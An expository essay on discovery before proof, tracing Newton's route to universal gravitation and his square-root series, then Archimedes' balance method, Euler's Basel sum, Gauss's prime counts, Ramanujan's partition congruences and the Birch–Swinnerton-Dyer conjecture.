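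The formula v²/r was the harder step. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens published it in 1673, but Newton had derived it independently in January 1665, while still an undergraduate. In *The Prehistory of the Principia from 1664 to 1686*, Whiteside (1991) reconstructs the argument from Newton's notebook. Newton imagined a ball bouncing round the inside of a circle so that it traced a square, and worked out the total push of the bounces. He then let the number of sides grow until the polygon became the circle.

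After Huygens published, anyone who accepted Kepler's third law could have derived the inverse-square law. Newton made this point in a June 1686 letter to the astronomer Edmond Halley, available on The Newton Project's website. He gave Huygens the credit for it and added that Boulliau had argued earlier for the same proportion on other grounds.

But the derivation assumes circular orbits, and it compares different planets, each at its own average distance. It doesn't show how the force on a single planet varies with its distance from the Sun, or what path the planet takes as a result.

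### Hooke's question and Halley's visit

Robert Hooke, an experimenter at the Royal Society in London, put that problem to Newton in letters of 1679 and 1680. Hooke had the inverse-square law and expected the path to be an ellipse, but he never produced a proof. In *Inductive Epoch of Newton*, Whewell repeats Halley's account that when Sir Christopher Wren offered Hooke forty shillings for a proof, Hooke said he had one but would keep it back for a while, so that others could try, fail and learn to value it.

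Halley went to Cambridge in August 1684 and asked Newton what curve a planet would follow if the Sun's attraction weakened with the square of the distance. According to a memorandum that The Newton Project reproduces, Newton immediately said it would be an ellipse and that he knew this because he had calculated it. He couldn't reproduce the proof on the spot. Newton later dated the proof to the winter of 1679–80, after Hooke's letters, and Whiteside lets his readers decide whether to believe him. In November Newton sent Halley a nine-page tract with the answer, and over the next two and a half years he expanded it into the *Principia*. Cohen writes in *Sixth Transformation* that the ellipse had previously seemed a lucky guess at best, but now a mathematician could prove it.

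Newton answered Hooke's claim to the credit in the same letter to Halley. He wrote that Kepler knew the orbit was an oval and "guest it to be Elliptical", and that Hooke had likewise only guessed that the inverse square was exact, and had guessed wrongly that it held down to the Earth's centre. (Inside a planet of uniform density, gravity gets weaker towards the centre.) Newton therefore claimed as much right to the inverse square as to the ellipse. This was unkind to Hooke, who had asked the right question and named the right curve, but Newton, unlike Hooke, had the argument that connected the force to the curve.

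### Equal areas and the ellipse

Newton began with the area law. He divided a planet's journey into short, equal intervals of time. If no force acts, the planet moves in a straight line and covers the same distance in each interval. Lines from the Sun to the planet's positions at the start and end of each interval form triangles with equal bases and the same height, so their areas are equal.

Now suppose the planet gets a sharp tug straight towards the Sun at the start of a step. The line from the Sun to the planet at that moment is the base of the triangle for that step. The tug moves the triangle's far corner parallel to that base, so the height and area stay the same. Newton then made the steps shorter and shorter until the tugs became a continuous pull.

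The area law holds for any force that points to a fixed centre, whatever its strength. Conversely, a body that sweeps out equal areas in equal times round a point must be under a force directed to that point. Kepler had reached the law by supposing that the Sun pushes the planets along their orbits. In Newton's mechanics, the law holds because the Sun only pulls the planets towards itself, since a push along the orbit would make the areas grow.

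The area law gives the direction of the force, and the shape of the orbit gives its strength. Whiteside sketches a short argument that starts from a remark Newton squeezed into his notebook in 1665. At any point on a curved path there is one circle that matches the bend best. If its radius is ρ, the part of the planet's acceleration at right angles to the path is v²/ρ, as it would be on that circle. Let θ be the angle between the path and the line to the Sun. If the whole acceleration a points to the Sun, then

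a sin θ = v²/ρ

For an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, ρ = p/sin³θ, where p is a fixed length for that ellipse. So

a = (v sin θ)²/p

By the area law, r × v sin θ has a constant value h, so v sin θ = h/r and

a = h²/(p r²)

This is the inverse-square law again, but now for a single planet at every point of its orbit. Newton had made the remark about the matching circle in 1665 and had a formula for ρ by 1671, but he didn't combine them in this way until the 1690s. The two textbooks he had learned astronomy from didn't mention the area law. That supports Patel's view that the lack of an empirical law can hold up a theorist.

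Halley had asked the reverse question, which was what curve a given force would produce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, Newton answered in the tract of 1684 that the path is an ellipse if the body isn't moving too fast, and otherwise a parabola or a hyperbola, which are open curves, so the body never returns. He also confirmed there that the third law still holds when the orbits are ellipses instead of circles.

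### The Moon test

Newton also argued that the force that keeps the planets in their orbits is the same one that makes an apple fall, and he tested this against the Moon's motion.

The Moon is about 60 Earth radii from the Earth's centre, and an apple on a tree is one Earth radius from it. If gravity reaches the Moon and weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon's acceleration should be 60², or 3,600, times smaller than the apple's. A falling apple accelerates at 9.81 metres per second per second, so the Moon should accelerate at about 0.00273 metres per second per second.

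The Moon's acceleration can also be calculated from its orbit, without any theory of gravity. The orbit has a radius of 60 Earth radii, about 382,000 kilometres, and takes 27 days, 7 hours and 43 minutes, or 2,360,580 seconds. The formula a = 4π²r/T² then gives 0.00271 metres per second squared, which is within 1% of the prediction.

Newton worked with distances fallen instead of accelerations. He calculated that the Moon falls 15.093 Paris feet towards the Earth in one minute (a Paris foot is about 32.5 centimetres). At the Earth's surface the force should be 3,600 times stronger, and a second is a sixtieth of a minute, so a stone there should fall the same distance in one second. Huygens's pendulum measurements gave 15.096 feet.

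Newton's data could not justify an agreement of one part in several thousand. Most of the astronomers he listed put the Moon between 59 and 60½ Earth radii away, and a change from 60 to 60½ alters the predicted fall at the surface by 2.5%. His figures for the month and the size of the Earth alone give a fall of 15.01 feet. He reached 15.09 by adding one part in 178 to allow for the Sun's pull on the Moon. Whiteside notes that in the first edition Newton had "no scruple" about stretching the Moon's distance slightly. The test was accurate to a few per cent, which was enough to rule out very different laws. A force that weakened with the cube of the distance, for example, would have made the Moon's acceleration sixty times smaller.

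In old age Newton said that he had first made the comparison in 1666 and found the two forces to "answer pretty nearly". His acquaintance William Whiston said that the first attempt failed, and that Newton suspected the Moon was held in its orbit partly by gravity and partly by vortices, the whirlpools of invisible matter that René Descartes believed carried the planets around the Sun. In the letter of 1686 Newton gave a version between these two, writing that he had done the calculation more than fifteen years earlier, though "not accurately enough". In the 1660s he was using Galileo's figure of 3,500 miles for the Earth's radius, which is really about 3,960 miles, and Galileo's figure makes the Moon's acceleration come out more than 10% too small. Whiteside found nothing in Newton's own papers to support the story of the falling apple, and he points out that Newton was still explaining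 the heavens with vortices in the early 1680s.

Two different forces can have the same strength. Newton argued that if the force that holds the Moon in its orbit were different from gravity, both would act on a stone near the ground, and it would fall about 30 feet in the first second instead of 15. Norton (2020), in *Newton on Universal Gravitation*, points out that this doesn't follow if one force acts only on heavenly matter and the other only on earthly matter. Newton excluded that possibility with a rule he had set down in advance, that we should assign the same causes to the same effects as far as possible. Norton would replace the rule with a factual assumption, that a piece of the Moon brought down to the Earth would fall like anything else.

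Newton then extended gravity to every body. Jupiter's moons, Saturn's moons and the planets all obey Kepler's third law, so he assigned them all the same kind of force. To find out whether gravity depends on what a body is made of, he hung two equal boxes on eleven-foot threads and compared gold, silver, lead, glass, sand, salt, wood, water and wheat. The pendulums swung in time, and he estimated that he would have noticed a difference of one part in a thousand. He concluded that weight is proportional to the quantity of matter. Since every action has an equal reaction, he reasoned that each body also attracts the Earth in proportion to its own matter.

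### Duhem's objection

Newton said that he had deduced gravity from the phenomena and made it general by induction, without inventing hypotheses. The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem thought this was impossible. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, he argues that universal gravitation "formally contradicts" Kepler's laws, so Newton could not have reached it by generalising from them. If every body attracts every other, the planets pull one another out of their ellipses and the Sun moves too. The ratio of T² to r³ then depends slightly on a planet's mass. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so its year is about two days shorter than that of a very small planet at the same distance, though by the third law the two should be equal.

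Duhem also argued that, because Kepler's laws are approximate, infinitely many force laws agree with them about equally well. Brahe's observations therefore allowed Newton to choose his law but did not require it. Duhem thought the real evidence came later, when astronomers calculated how the planets depart from Kepler's laws and compared the whole theory with their observations, as when they found Neptune near its predicted place.

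Newton knew about the contradiction. In a passage he added to his tract soon after sending it to London, he wrote that the planets "neither move exactly in ellipses nor revolve twice in the same orbit". He thought no human mind could calculate the true motions exactly.

Historians have questioned Duhem's view that Newton began from established laws. Curtis Wilson's *From Kepler's laws, so-called, to universal gravitation* (1970) shows that astronomers before the *Principia* spoke of "Kepler's hypothesis", and that the habit of calling his results laws dates from Voltaire's popular book on Newton in 1738. The astronomers had good reason for caution, because Smith, in *Closing the Loop*, counts seven methods of calculating planetary positions that Newton knew, all accurate to within about five arcminutes. All seven used an ellipse, but only Kepler and the English astronomer Jeremiah Horrocks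 used the area law, and the others replaced it with geometrical constructions.

On the main point, though, Wilson is closer to Duhem than to Newton. He thinks that universal gravitation began as a conjecture that competed with others, and that Newton had no satisfactory argument for it before the summer of 1684. Until then, Newton lacked the step from the pendulum experiments to the mutual attraction of all bodies. Wilson regards that step as an unprecedented feat of logic, far more than a simple generalisation.

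George Smith, a philosopher and historian of science, replies to Duhem. He notes that the phrase *quam proxime*, "very nearly", occurs 139 times in the *Principia*, and that Newton took care to prove his key steps in approximate form. For example, if the areas are very nearly equal, the force points very nearly to the centre. Newton drew an approximate conclusion from approximate premises, and the conclusion doesn't contradict them.

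This is also why Newton never used the ellipse as evidence for the inverse-square law, although textbooks often derive the law from it, as the physicist James Clerk Maxwell did in the nineteenth century. Newton proved the theorem, but an orbit that is very nearly an ellipse doesn't guarantee a force that is very nearly inverse-square. A force that grows in proportion to the distance also produces an ellipse, although with the attracting body at its centre, and the planets' orbits are so nearly circular that their shape is weak evidence.

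Newton relied instead on the fact that the orbits don't turn. If the force varies as the distance to the power n, a planet on a nearly circular orbit travels 360°/√(3 + n) between successive farthest points from the Sun. For n = −2 this is exactly 360°, so the farthest point stays where it is. For n = −2.01 it is 361.8°, so the farthest point of Mars's orbit would move by more than 90° in a century, which astronomers would have noticed. Among simple power laws, this test leaves only those extremely close to the inverse square, although Duhem was right that there are infinitely many alternatives.

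To get from "very nearly" to "exactly", Newton relied on another of his rules, that we should treat a proposition gathered from phenomena as exactly or very nearly true until other phenomena correct it. Smith reads this as a research strategy, because if the law is exact, every steady departure from the calculated orbit must have a physical cause that someone can look for. Newton could also say that Kepler's area law would hold exactly if no other bodies disturbed the planet. Smith argues that this sets the area law apart from its rivals, and that a competing theory would have had to say when one of the geometrical constructions would hold exactly.

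I find Smith's reply stronger against Duhem's first argument than against his second.

The inference is sound as an approximation, but Newton took a risk by treating the result as exact when some of the evidence was against him. He calculated that the Sun's pull accounted for only half the rate at which the long axis of the Moon's orbit turns. Norton concludes that the separate steps are deductions but the argument as a whole is inductive. Maxwell (2013), in *Three Criticisms of Newton's Inductive Argument in the Principia*, thinks that Duhem's criticism can be answered, but objects that Newton's rules rest on assumptions about nature that scientists ought to state and examine. The first rule does rest on such an assumption, since Newton defended it by saying that nature is pleased with simplicity.

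### The series for the square root

Newton's best-known early result in pure mathematics came from spotting a pattern. In 1676 he sent Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, through the secretary of the Royal Society, a rule for turning roots into infinite sums, and Leibniz asked where it came from. Newton replied on 24 October, in the letter excerpted as *Auszug aus einem Brief an Leibniz (bzw. Oldenburg)*, that he had "chanced on" such series as a student, before he knew any systematic way of producing them. In a draft letter on The Newton Project's website, he dated the discovery to the winter of 1664, when he was reading the English mathematician John Wallis.

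Newton wanted the area under part of a circle. The upper half of a circle of radius 1 has the equation y = √(1 − x²), or (1 − x²)^(1/2). Nobody could find the area under that curve for a general x. The areas for whole-number powers of 1 − x² were easy to find, because multiplying them out leaves only terms in powers of x, and mathematicians knew that the area under xⁿ from 0 to x is xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1). Following Wallis, Newton put the curves in order of their exponents and looked at the gaps between the whole-number powers.

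| Power of (1 − x²) | Area from 0 to x |
|---|---|
| 0 | x |
| 1/2 | ? |
| 1 | x − x³/3 |
| 3/2 | ? |
| 2 | x − 2x³/3 + x⁵/5 |
| 5/2 | ? |
| 3 | x − 3x³/3 + 3x⁵/5 − x⁷/7 |

Every area begins with x, the signs alternate and the denominators are the odd numbers. The numerators are 1; then 1, 1; then 1, 2, 1; then 1, 3, 3, 1. Newton recognised them as the digits of the powers of 11 (1, 11, 121, 1331), which are also the rows of Pascal's triangle. In each row the second number is the power, m. He found that he could get the rest by multiplying m successively by (m − 1)/2, (m − 2)/3, (m − 3)/4 and so on. For m = 3 this gives 3, then 3 × 2/2 = 3, then 3 × 1/3 = 1, then 0, which ends the row.

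He then put m = 1/2 into the same rule, although he had found it only for whole numbers:

- 1/2
- 1/2 × (−1/2)/2 = −1/8
- −1/8 × (−3/2)/3 = 1/16
- 1/16 × (−5/2)/4 = −5/128

This row never reaches zero, so the sum goes on for ever. With the alternating signs and the odd denominators put back, the area under the circle is

x − (1/2)x³/3 − (1/8)x⁵/5 − (1/16)x⁷/7 − (5/128)x⁹/9 − …

Newton soon saw that he could get the curve itself by leaving out the denominators 3, 5, 7 and 9 and lowering each power of x by one:

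√(1 − x²) = 1 − x²/2 − x⁴/8 − x⁶/16 − 5x⁸/128 − …

For x = 0.5, these five terms add up to 0.86606, and the square root of 0.75 is 0.86603.

The known rows of the table could not determine the value at one half. Adding a term that vanishes at every whole number, such as a multiple of sin(πm), to a formula that fits those rows gives another that also fits them but has a different value at one half. Duhem found the same problem with Kepler's laws, which many different force laws fit. But Newton could check his series exactly, because if it is the square root of 1 − x², multiplying it by itself must give 1 − x². In the product, the terms in x² add up to −x². The coefficients of x⁴ are −1/8 − 1/8 + 1/4, which add up to zero, as do those of x⁶, −1/16 − 1/16 + 1/16 + 1/16. The terms in x⁸ also cancel.

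Newton called this "sure proof", and he checked the cube root the same way, by multiplying its series by itself twice. By modern standards, cancelling the first few terms is strong evidence, but a proof would have to cover all of them. The check also led him to ask whether he could extract the series directly by the ordinary arithmetic of square roots instead of guessing it, and he found that he could. The commentary *Newton schools Leibniz on power series in the "Epistola Posterior"* compares Newton's initial guess to children's games of guessing the next number.

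### Did Kepler guess and Newton deduce?

Newton himself contrasted Kepler's guessing with his own proof, in a 1686 letter defending his priority against Hooke. The contrast is partly fair for the ellipse, since Newton proved that an inverse-square force produces one and Kepler had no comparable proof. But Kepler did more than guess, and Newton's law of gravity was partly conjecture. In the same letter, Newton called his earlier theory of what causes gravity "one of my guesses". His series also began as a guess, and he was sure of it only after he had multiplied it out.

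Newton had an advantage over Kepler because he could calculate a great deal from his conjectures and compare the results with facts he had not used to form them, such as how far a stone falls in Paris in one second. Kepler's music of the planets allowed far fewer such tests.

Patel's account of Kepler and Newton as successive stages fits Kepler's third law best, because Newton's short route to the inverse-square law depended on it. The account fits the area law less well. A machine that collected every rule that fitted Brahe's observations would have given Newton the area law along with several alternatives of about the same accuracy, and he could not have told from the observations alone which one to explain.

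## Mathematical results found before they were proved

Kepler could test his third law on six planets, and his measurements of all of them contained errors. A mathematician who sees a pattern in a list of whole numbers can calculate more of the list exactly, and may eventually prove that the pattern always holds. Newton's series for the square root began as a guess. Four other famous results and one famous conjecture also began without a proof.

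### Archimedes and the imaginary balance

In about 250 BC the Greek mathematician Archimedes, in *Method concerning mechanical theorems*, told Eratosthenes how he had discovered some of his results about areas and volumes. He imagined cutting a shape into thin slices and weighing them against the slices of a shape he already understood. Scholars knew of the text only by reputation until 1906, when Johan Ludvig Heiberg found a tenth-century copy in Constantinople under the words of a medieval prayer book. Thomas Heath remarks in *The Method of Archimedes* (1912) that the Greek geometers otherwise seem to have removed every trace of how they reached their theorems. Their finished proofs are therefore a poor guide to how they made their discoveries.

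His first example was a segment of a parabola, the region between the curve and a straight line that cuts across it. He found that its area is four thirds that of the triangle with the same base and height. In modern notation, take the parabola y = x(1 − x), which meets the x-axis at 0 and 1. The triangle has base 1 and height 1/4, so its area is 1/8, and the segment should have area 4/3 × 1/8 = 1/6.

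The line y = 1 − x is tangent to the parabola at x = 1. Together with the two axes it forms a larger triangle, with an area of 1/2. At distance x from the left-hand corner, a vertical slice of this triangle has length 1 − x, and a vertical slice of the segment has length x(1 − x).

Two weights balance on a lever when weight times distance from the pivot is the same on both sides. Here the pivot is at the left-hand corner. The slice of the triangle stays where it is, with weight 1 − x at distance x. The slice of the segment, which has weight x(1 − x), is moved to distance 1 on the other side of the pivot. Both products are x(1 − x), so the slices balance for every x.

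The whole triangle, left in place, must therefore balance the whole segment hung at distance 1. A triangle balances as if all its weight were at its centre of gravity, which in this case is 1/3 of the way along from the pivot. So

area of segment × 1 = 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6

Archimedes wrote that this did not demonstrate the theorem, though it gave "a certain impression that the conclusion is true". He didn't say what was missing, but the most likely gap is the assumption that a shape is made up of the lines inside it, since a line has no width and so no area. The philosopher Democritus had already raised a similar puzzle about the cone. If neighbouring slices of a cone are unequal, its side must have steps, and if they are equal, it must be a cylinder.

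Archimedes had already published a geometrical proof that used neither weights nor slices. He drew the triangle inside the segment, then a smaller triangle in each of the two gaps, then one in each of the four remaining gaps, and so on. Each round adds a quarter as much area as the one before, so the total gets as close as you like to 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 of the first triangle, but never exceeds it. If the segment were larger than that, the gaps would eventually be smaller than the excess, and the triangles would total more than 4/3. If it were smaller, the triangles would eventually total more than the segment that contains them. Both are impossible, so the segment is exactly 4/3 of the first triangle.

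Nobody knows how long Archimedes took to prove a result after finding it with the balance. He said that knowing what to look for makes a proof easier to find. He also thought Democritus deserved a good share of the credit for the theorem that a cone has a third of the volume of the cylinder around it, which Democritus stated and Eudoxus later proved.

Using the balance, Archimedes found that a sphere has four times the volume of a cone whose base is a great circle (a circle round the sphere's widest part) and whose height is the radius. He knew that a circle has the same area as a triangle with the circumference as its base and the radius as its height. By analogy, he supposed that a sphere has the same volume as a cone with the sphere's surface area as its base and the radius as its height. The two cones have the same height, so the second must have four times the base of the first. The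 sphere's surface area would then be four great circles, or 4πr². Heath points out that Archimedes proved the surface area first and the volume second in his finished treatise on the sphere. Like Kepler in *Astronomia nova*, he presented his results in a different order from their discovery.

### Euler and the sum of the inverse squares

The Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli (1654–1705) wanted the exact sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, in which each term is one divided by a square number. He failed, and wrote that he would be much obliged to anyone who succeeded. Adding the terms directly is a slow way to approximate the sum. The first thousand come to 1.64393, which is still wrong in the third decimal place. Leonhard Euler (1707–1783), a pupil of Bernoulli's younger brother, found a faster formula and calculated the sum as 1.644934. *Induction and Analogy in Mathematics* (Polya, 1954)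 uses Euler's next step as its main example of discovery by analogy.

The analogy starts from a fact about ordinary polynomials. If the constant term is 1, the coefficient of x is minus the sum of the reciprocals of the roots. For example, 1 − 5x/6 + x²/6 is zero when x is 2 or 3, and it equals (1 − x/2)(1 − x/3), so the coefficient of x is −(1/2 + 1/3), or −5/6.

The sine function has a similar form, except that its terms never end:

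sin x = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − …

It is zero at 0, ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on. Dividing by x removes the root at 0 and leaves a series that starts with 1. Euler treated this series as a polynomial with infinitely many roots and wrote it as a product, pairing the bracket for each root with the bracket for its negative:

1 − x²/6 + x⁴/120 − … = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

The coefficient of x² on the left is −1/6. On the right it is −(1/π² + 1/4π² + 1/9π² + …). Setting these equal and multiplying by −π² gives

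1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6

This is 1.644934, as Euler had calculated. He presented the result to the St Petersburg Academy on 5 December 1735.

The weak point in Euler's argument is the product, because the roots and the value at 0 determine a polynomial but not a function in general. Ed Sandifer (2004), in *Basel Problem with Integrals*, gives the example of (sin x)/x multiplied by eˣ, which has the same roots and the same value at 0 as (sin x)/x but is a different function. Multiplying (sin x)/x by e to the power x² also preserves the roots and the value at 0, but it changes the coefficient of x² to 5/6. Euler's reasoning would then make the sum of the inverse squares −5π²/6, which is impossible because every term is positive.

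Euler knew that his step was daring, and he gave reasons for trusting it. In the paper itself, Euler, in *On the sums of series of reciprocals*, reports that multiplying the calculated sum by six and taking the square root gives the digits of π. The same method gave π⁴/90 for the sum of the inverse fourth powers, which also agreed with calculation. He then applied it to 1 − sin x, which is zero at π/2, −3π/2, 5π/2 and so on. The curve only touches zero at these points, so each root counts twice, and comparing the coefficients of x gives

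1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + … = π/4

Leibniz had found this series long before, by other means. Euler called the agreement "a great confirmation".

Euler's formula had no number he could adjust, and it agreed with the calculated value to the last decimal place. This was much better evidence than Kepler had for the notes he assigned to the Earth, since Kepler had many musical intervals to choose from.

He found a proof that avoids the product six years later and published it in 1743 in a little-read French journal. It starts from the arcsine, the angle s whose sine is x. As x goes from 0 to 1, s goes from 0 to π/2, so the area under the line y = s between those limits is half of (π/2)², or π²/8. Euler calculated the same area a second way, by expanding the arcsine with Newton's binomial series:

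s = x + (1/2)x³/3 + (1·3)/(2·4) x⁵/5 + …

He multiplied each term by 1/√(1 − x²), the rate at which s changes with x, and integrated from 0 to 1. The integrals of the powers x, x³ and x⁵ come to 1, 2/3 and (2·4)/(3·5). Multiplied by their coefficients, these become 1, 1/9 and 1/25, and the pattern continues, so

1 + 1/9 + 1/25 + 1/49 + … = π²/8

This is the sum for odd numbers only. Every whole number is an odd number times a power of two, so its square is an odd square times a power of four. Multiplying the sum by 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, which is 4/3, therefore brings in the even squares and gives π²/6. According to Sandifer, this proof needs only a few routine additions to satisfy a modern mathematician. Nineteenth-century mathematicians also justified the infinite product, so Euler's original formula was right as well.

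Euler's method for summing the inverse squares works only for even powers. He could calculate the sum of the inverse cubes, 1.2020569…, as accurately as he wanted, but he never found a formula for it like the one for squares.

### Gauss and the count of primes

In 1791 the Duke of Brunswick gave the fourteen-year-old Gauss a book of tables of natural logarithms and prime numbers. Yuri Tschinkel (2005), in *About the Cover*, thinks that seeing the two side by side may have suggested the link between them. Within a year or two Gauss was counting the primes in each block of a thousand numbers. There are 168 in the first block, 135 in the second, 112 in the tenth and 98 in the fiftieth. He saw that, despite fluctuations, the proportion of primes near a number n is about 1/ln n, where ln n is the natural logarithm of n. This gives about 109 primes for the tenth block and 93 for the fiftieth.

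A simple way to turn that proportion into a total is to apply the proportion at x to all the numbers below it, which gives x/ln x. This estimate is too low because smaller numbers are more often prime. Gauss preferred to let the proportion vary by taking the area under the curve 1/ln t up to x, called the logarithmic integral. The French mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre published a third formula, x/(ln x − 1.08366), in 1808, with the constant chosen to fit the tables.

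| Up to | Number of primes | x/ln x | Legendre's formula | Logarithmic integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,229 | 1,086 | 1,231 | 1,246 |
| 1,000,000 | 78,498 | 72,382 | 78,543 | 78,628 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 50,847,534 | 48,254,942 | 50,917,519 | 50,849,235 |

For the number of primes up to a million, Legendre's formula is off by 45 and Gauss's by 130. Gauss compared the two formulas with counts of primes up to three million in a letter to the astronomer Johann Encke in December 1849, which *A History of the Prime Number Theorem* (Goldstein, 1973) prints in full. Legendre's formula had the smaller error every time, but Gauss pointed out that its errors seemed to grow faster. The constant needed to make Legendre's formula fit perfectly also kept changing, from 1.090 at half a million to 1.073 at three million. Gauss would not guess its limit, which mathematicians now know is 1.

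A search that scored formulas only by how well they fitted Gauss's counts would have chosen Legendre's. At a billion, far beyond any table Gauss had, Legendre's formula is off by about 70,000, while Gauss's, the logarithmic integral, is off by 1,701. Gauss had the better formula because he started from a simple rule for the proportion of primes. He told Encke that he expected the simplicity to lie in the proportion rather than in the total.

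The conjecture was that these formulas are right in the long run, meaning that the true count of primes up to x, divided by x/ln x, approaches 1 as x grows. It is now the prime number theorem. The Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev made progress toward a proof in the early 1850s. He showed that for large x the ratio stays between about 0.92 and 1.11, and that if it has a limit, the limit is 1.

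Bernhard Riemann supplied the main idea for a proof in 1859. He used the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, whose value at s = 2 is Euler's sum. Euler had shown that ζ(s) is also a product with one factor for each prime. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and found an exact formula for a weighted count of the primes up to x. The formula is x, minus a correction for each zero of the function, minus some small terms. The correction for a zero with real part b grows like x to the power b. If every zero has a real part below 1, each correction becomes negligible compared with x as x grows.

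Jacques Hadamard and Charles de la Vallée Poussin independently proved the theorem in 1896, about 103 years after Gauss's first counts, by showing that the zeros lie far enough from the line where the real part is 1. Riemann had also conjectured that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. This conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, would limit the error in Gauss's formula to roughly the square root of x.

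### Ramanujan and the table of partitions

A partition of a whole number is a way of writing it as a sum of whole numbers, ignoring the order. The number 4 has five partitions: 4, 3 + 1, 2 + 2, 2 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. This is written p(4) = 5. In the 1910s the British mathematician Percy MacMahon calculated p(n) by hand up to p(200), which is nearly four trillion. Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920), an Indian mathematician then working at Cambridge, studied MacMahon's table. Here are its first thirty values in rows of five.

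| n | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 to 9 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 22 | 30 |
| 10 to 14 | 42 | 56 | 77 | 101 | 135 |
| 15 to 19 | 176 | 231 | 297 | 385 | 490 |
| 20 to 24 | 627 | 792 | 1,002 | 1,255 | 1,575 |
| 25 to 29 | 1,958 | 2,436 | 3,010 | 3,718 | 4,565 |

Ramanujan noticed that every number in the last column is a multiple of 5. He also noticed that every seventh value starting at n = 5 is a multiple of 7 (7, 77, 490, 2,436), and every eleventh value starting at n = 6 is a multiple of 11 (11, 297, 3,718). MacMahon's table contains 40 values that test the first pattern. If each had a one-in-five chance of being a multiple of 5, the odds against all 40 being multiples of 5 would be about 10²⁸ to one.

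Ramanujan proved the patterns for 5 and 7 in a paper of 1919, only a year or so after MacMahon's table appeared in print. His Cambridge colleague G. H. Hardy published the proof for 11 in 1921 from a manuscript that Ramanujan had left at his death. The clearest argument for 5 uses an identity that Ramanujan also found. Take the last column of the table as the coefficients of a series in a variable q:

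5 + 30q + 135q² + 490q³ + … = 5 × [(1 − q⁵)(1 − q¹⁰)(1 − q¹⁵)…]⁵ / [(1 − q)(1 − q²)(1 − q³)…]⁶

The fraction on the right expands to 1 + 6q + 27q² + 98q³ + ⋯, where every coefficient is a whole number. The 5 in front multiplies them all, so every number in the column is a multiple of 5.

Ramanujan also guessed a more general rule for multiples of powers of 5, 7 and 11, which was wrong. It held in the table for 25, 49, 121 and 125. For 343 (7 × 7 × 7), the first case to test is p(243), but the table stopped at 200, so the only evidence was an analogy with smaller powers. In the 1930s Hansraj Gupta extended the table, and Sarvadaman Chowla noticed that p(243) is not a multiple of 343. Later mathematicians proved a corrected rule.

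Ramanujan's identity proves that you can divide the partitions of 4, 9 or 14 into five equal groups, but it doesn't show how. In 1944 Freeman Dyson, then a student at Cambridge, guessed that you could do it by subtracting the number of parts in each partition from its largest part, then grouping the partitions by the remainder when the result is divided by 5. For the five partitions of 4, the subtraction gives 3, 1, 0, −1 and −3, and the remainders are 3, 1, 0, 4 and 2, so each group contains one partition. Dyson had checked enough cases to believe that the groups would always be equal, and that the same method would work for 7, though it fails for 11. Oliver Atkin and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer proved him right ten years later.

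### Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer's computer calculations

Around 1960 Swinnerton-Dyer and Bryan Birch used an early computer at Cambridge to study rational points on elliptic curves, which have equations such as y² = x³ − 2. A point is rational if x and y are both whole numbers or fractions. One rational point on this curve is x = 3, y = 5, since 27 − 2 = 25. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at x = 129/100, which gives another rational point, and repeating this and similar constructions produces infinitely many. The rank of a curve is the number of independent points needed to build all the rest, not counting points that generate only finitely many points. This curve has rank 1, and a curve of rank 0 has only finitely many rational points.

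No known method was guaranteed to find the rank of every curve. But it is easy to count solutions if you keep only remainders after division by a prime p. For y² = x³ − 2 and p = 5, x³ − 2 leaves remainders of 3, 4, 1, 0 and 2 as x goes from 0 to 4. A square can leave only 0, 1 or 4, so y has two possible values when the remainder is 4, two when it is 1 and one when it is 0. That makes five solutions, and mathematicians add one more for a point at infinity, so the count N is 6 and N/p is 6/5.

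A rational point on the curve gives a solution modulo almost every prime, so Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer suspected that curves with many rational points would have slightly more solutions than average. They took curves whose rank they knew and multiplied the values of N/p for all primes p up to X, where N is the number of solutions modulo p. The product seemed to grow in proportion to (ln X)^r, where r is the rank, so it should level off for rank 0 and grow like ln X for rank 1.

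Their data were exact, but the pattern was hard to see, because ln X only doubles between X = 1,000 and X = 1,000,000 and the product jumps up and down with each new prime. In the 1960s they published the conjecture in terms of a function L(s), built from the same counts, which behaves at s = 1 roughly like one divided by the product. The conjecture is that the rank equals the number of times L(s) is zero at s = 1, in the sense in which x² is zero twice at x = 0. At the time, nobody had shown that L(s) has a value at s = 1 for most curves. That followed from a theorem completed in 2001, which extended Andrew Wiles's work on Fermat's last theorem.

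Work by Benedict Gross, Don Zagier and Victor Kolyvagin in the 1980s settles the simplest cases. If L(s) is not zero at s = 1, the rank is 0, and if it has a simple zero there, the rank is 1. The general conjecture is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In November 2025, about 65 years after the first calculations, Yang-Hui He (2025), in *Mathematics*, still counted it among the six unsolved problems.

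### Exact data and final proofs

Yang-Hui He uses the name "Platonic data" for numbers like these, which have no statistical error and, when they are whole numbers, no rounding error either. They also take less time to collect. Brahe spent decades on his observations, whereas Gauss told Encke that he often used an idle quarter of an hour to count the primes in another thousand numbers. People still make mistakes when they count. A student of Goldstein's checked Gauss's tables by computer and found, for example, a block with 77 primes in which Gauss had counted 87. Gauss's mistakes below a million nearly cancelled out, leaving his total only three too high. Anyone can correct such errors by counting again, but nobody can now repeat an observation of Mars from 1593.

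Duhem's problem remains however many cases are checked, because infinitely many formulas agree with any finite list. A proof removes the problem by covering every number, and physics has no equivalent of proof.

A proof may also use very little of the evidence that made people believe the result. Archimedes left the weighing out of his published geometrical proof, and Euler's proof with the arcsine doesn't involve the roots of a polynomial. The proof of the prime number theorem needed a theory of functions of complex numbers that hardly existed when Gauss began to count primes. Ramanujan, unlike Gauss, already had most of the tools he needed, which is one reason the delays between discovery and proof vary so much.

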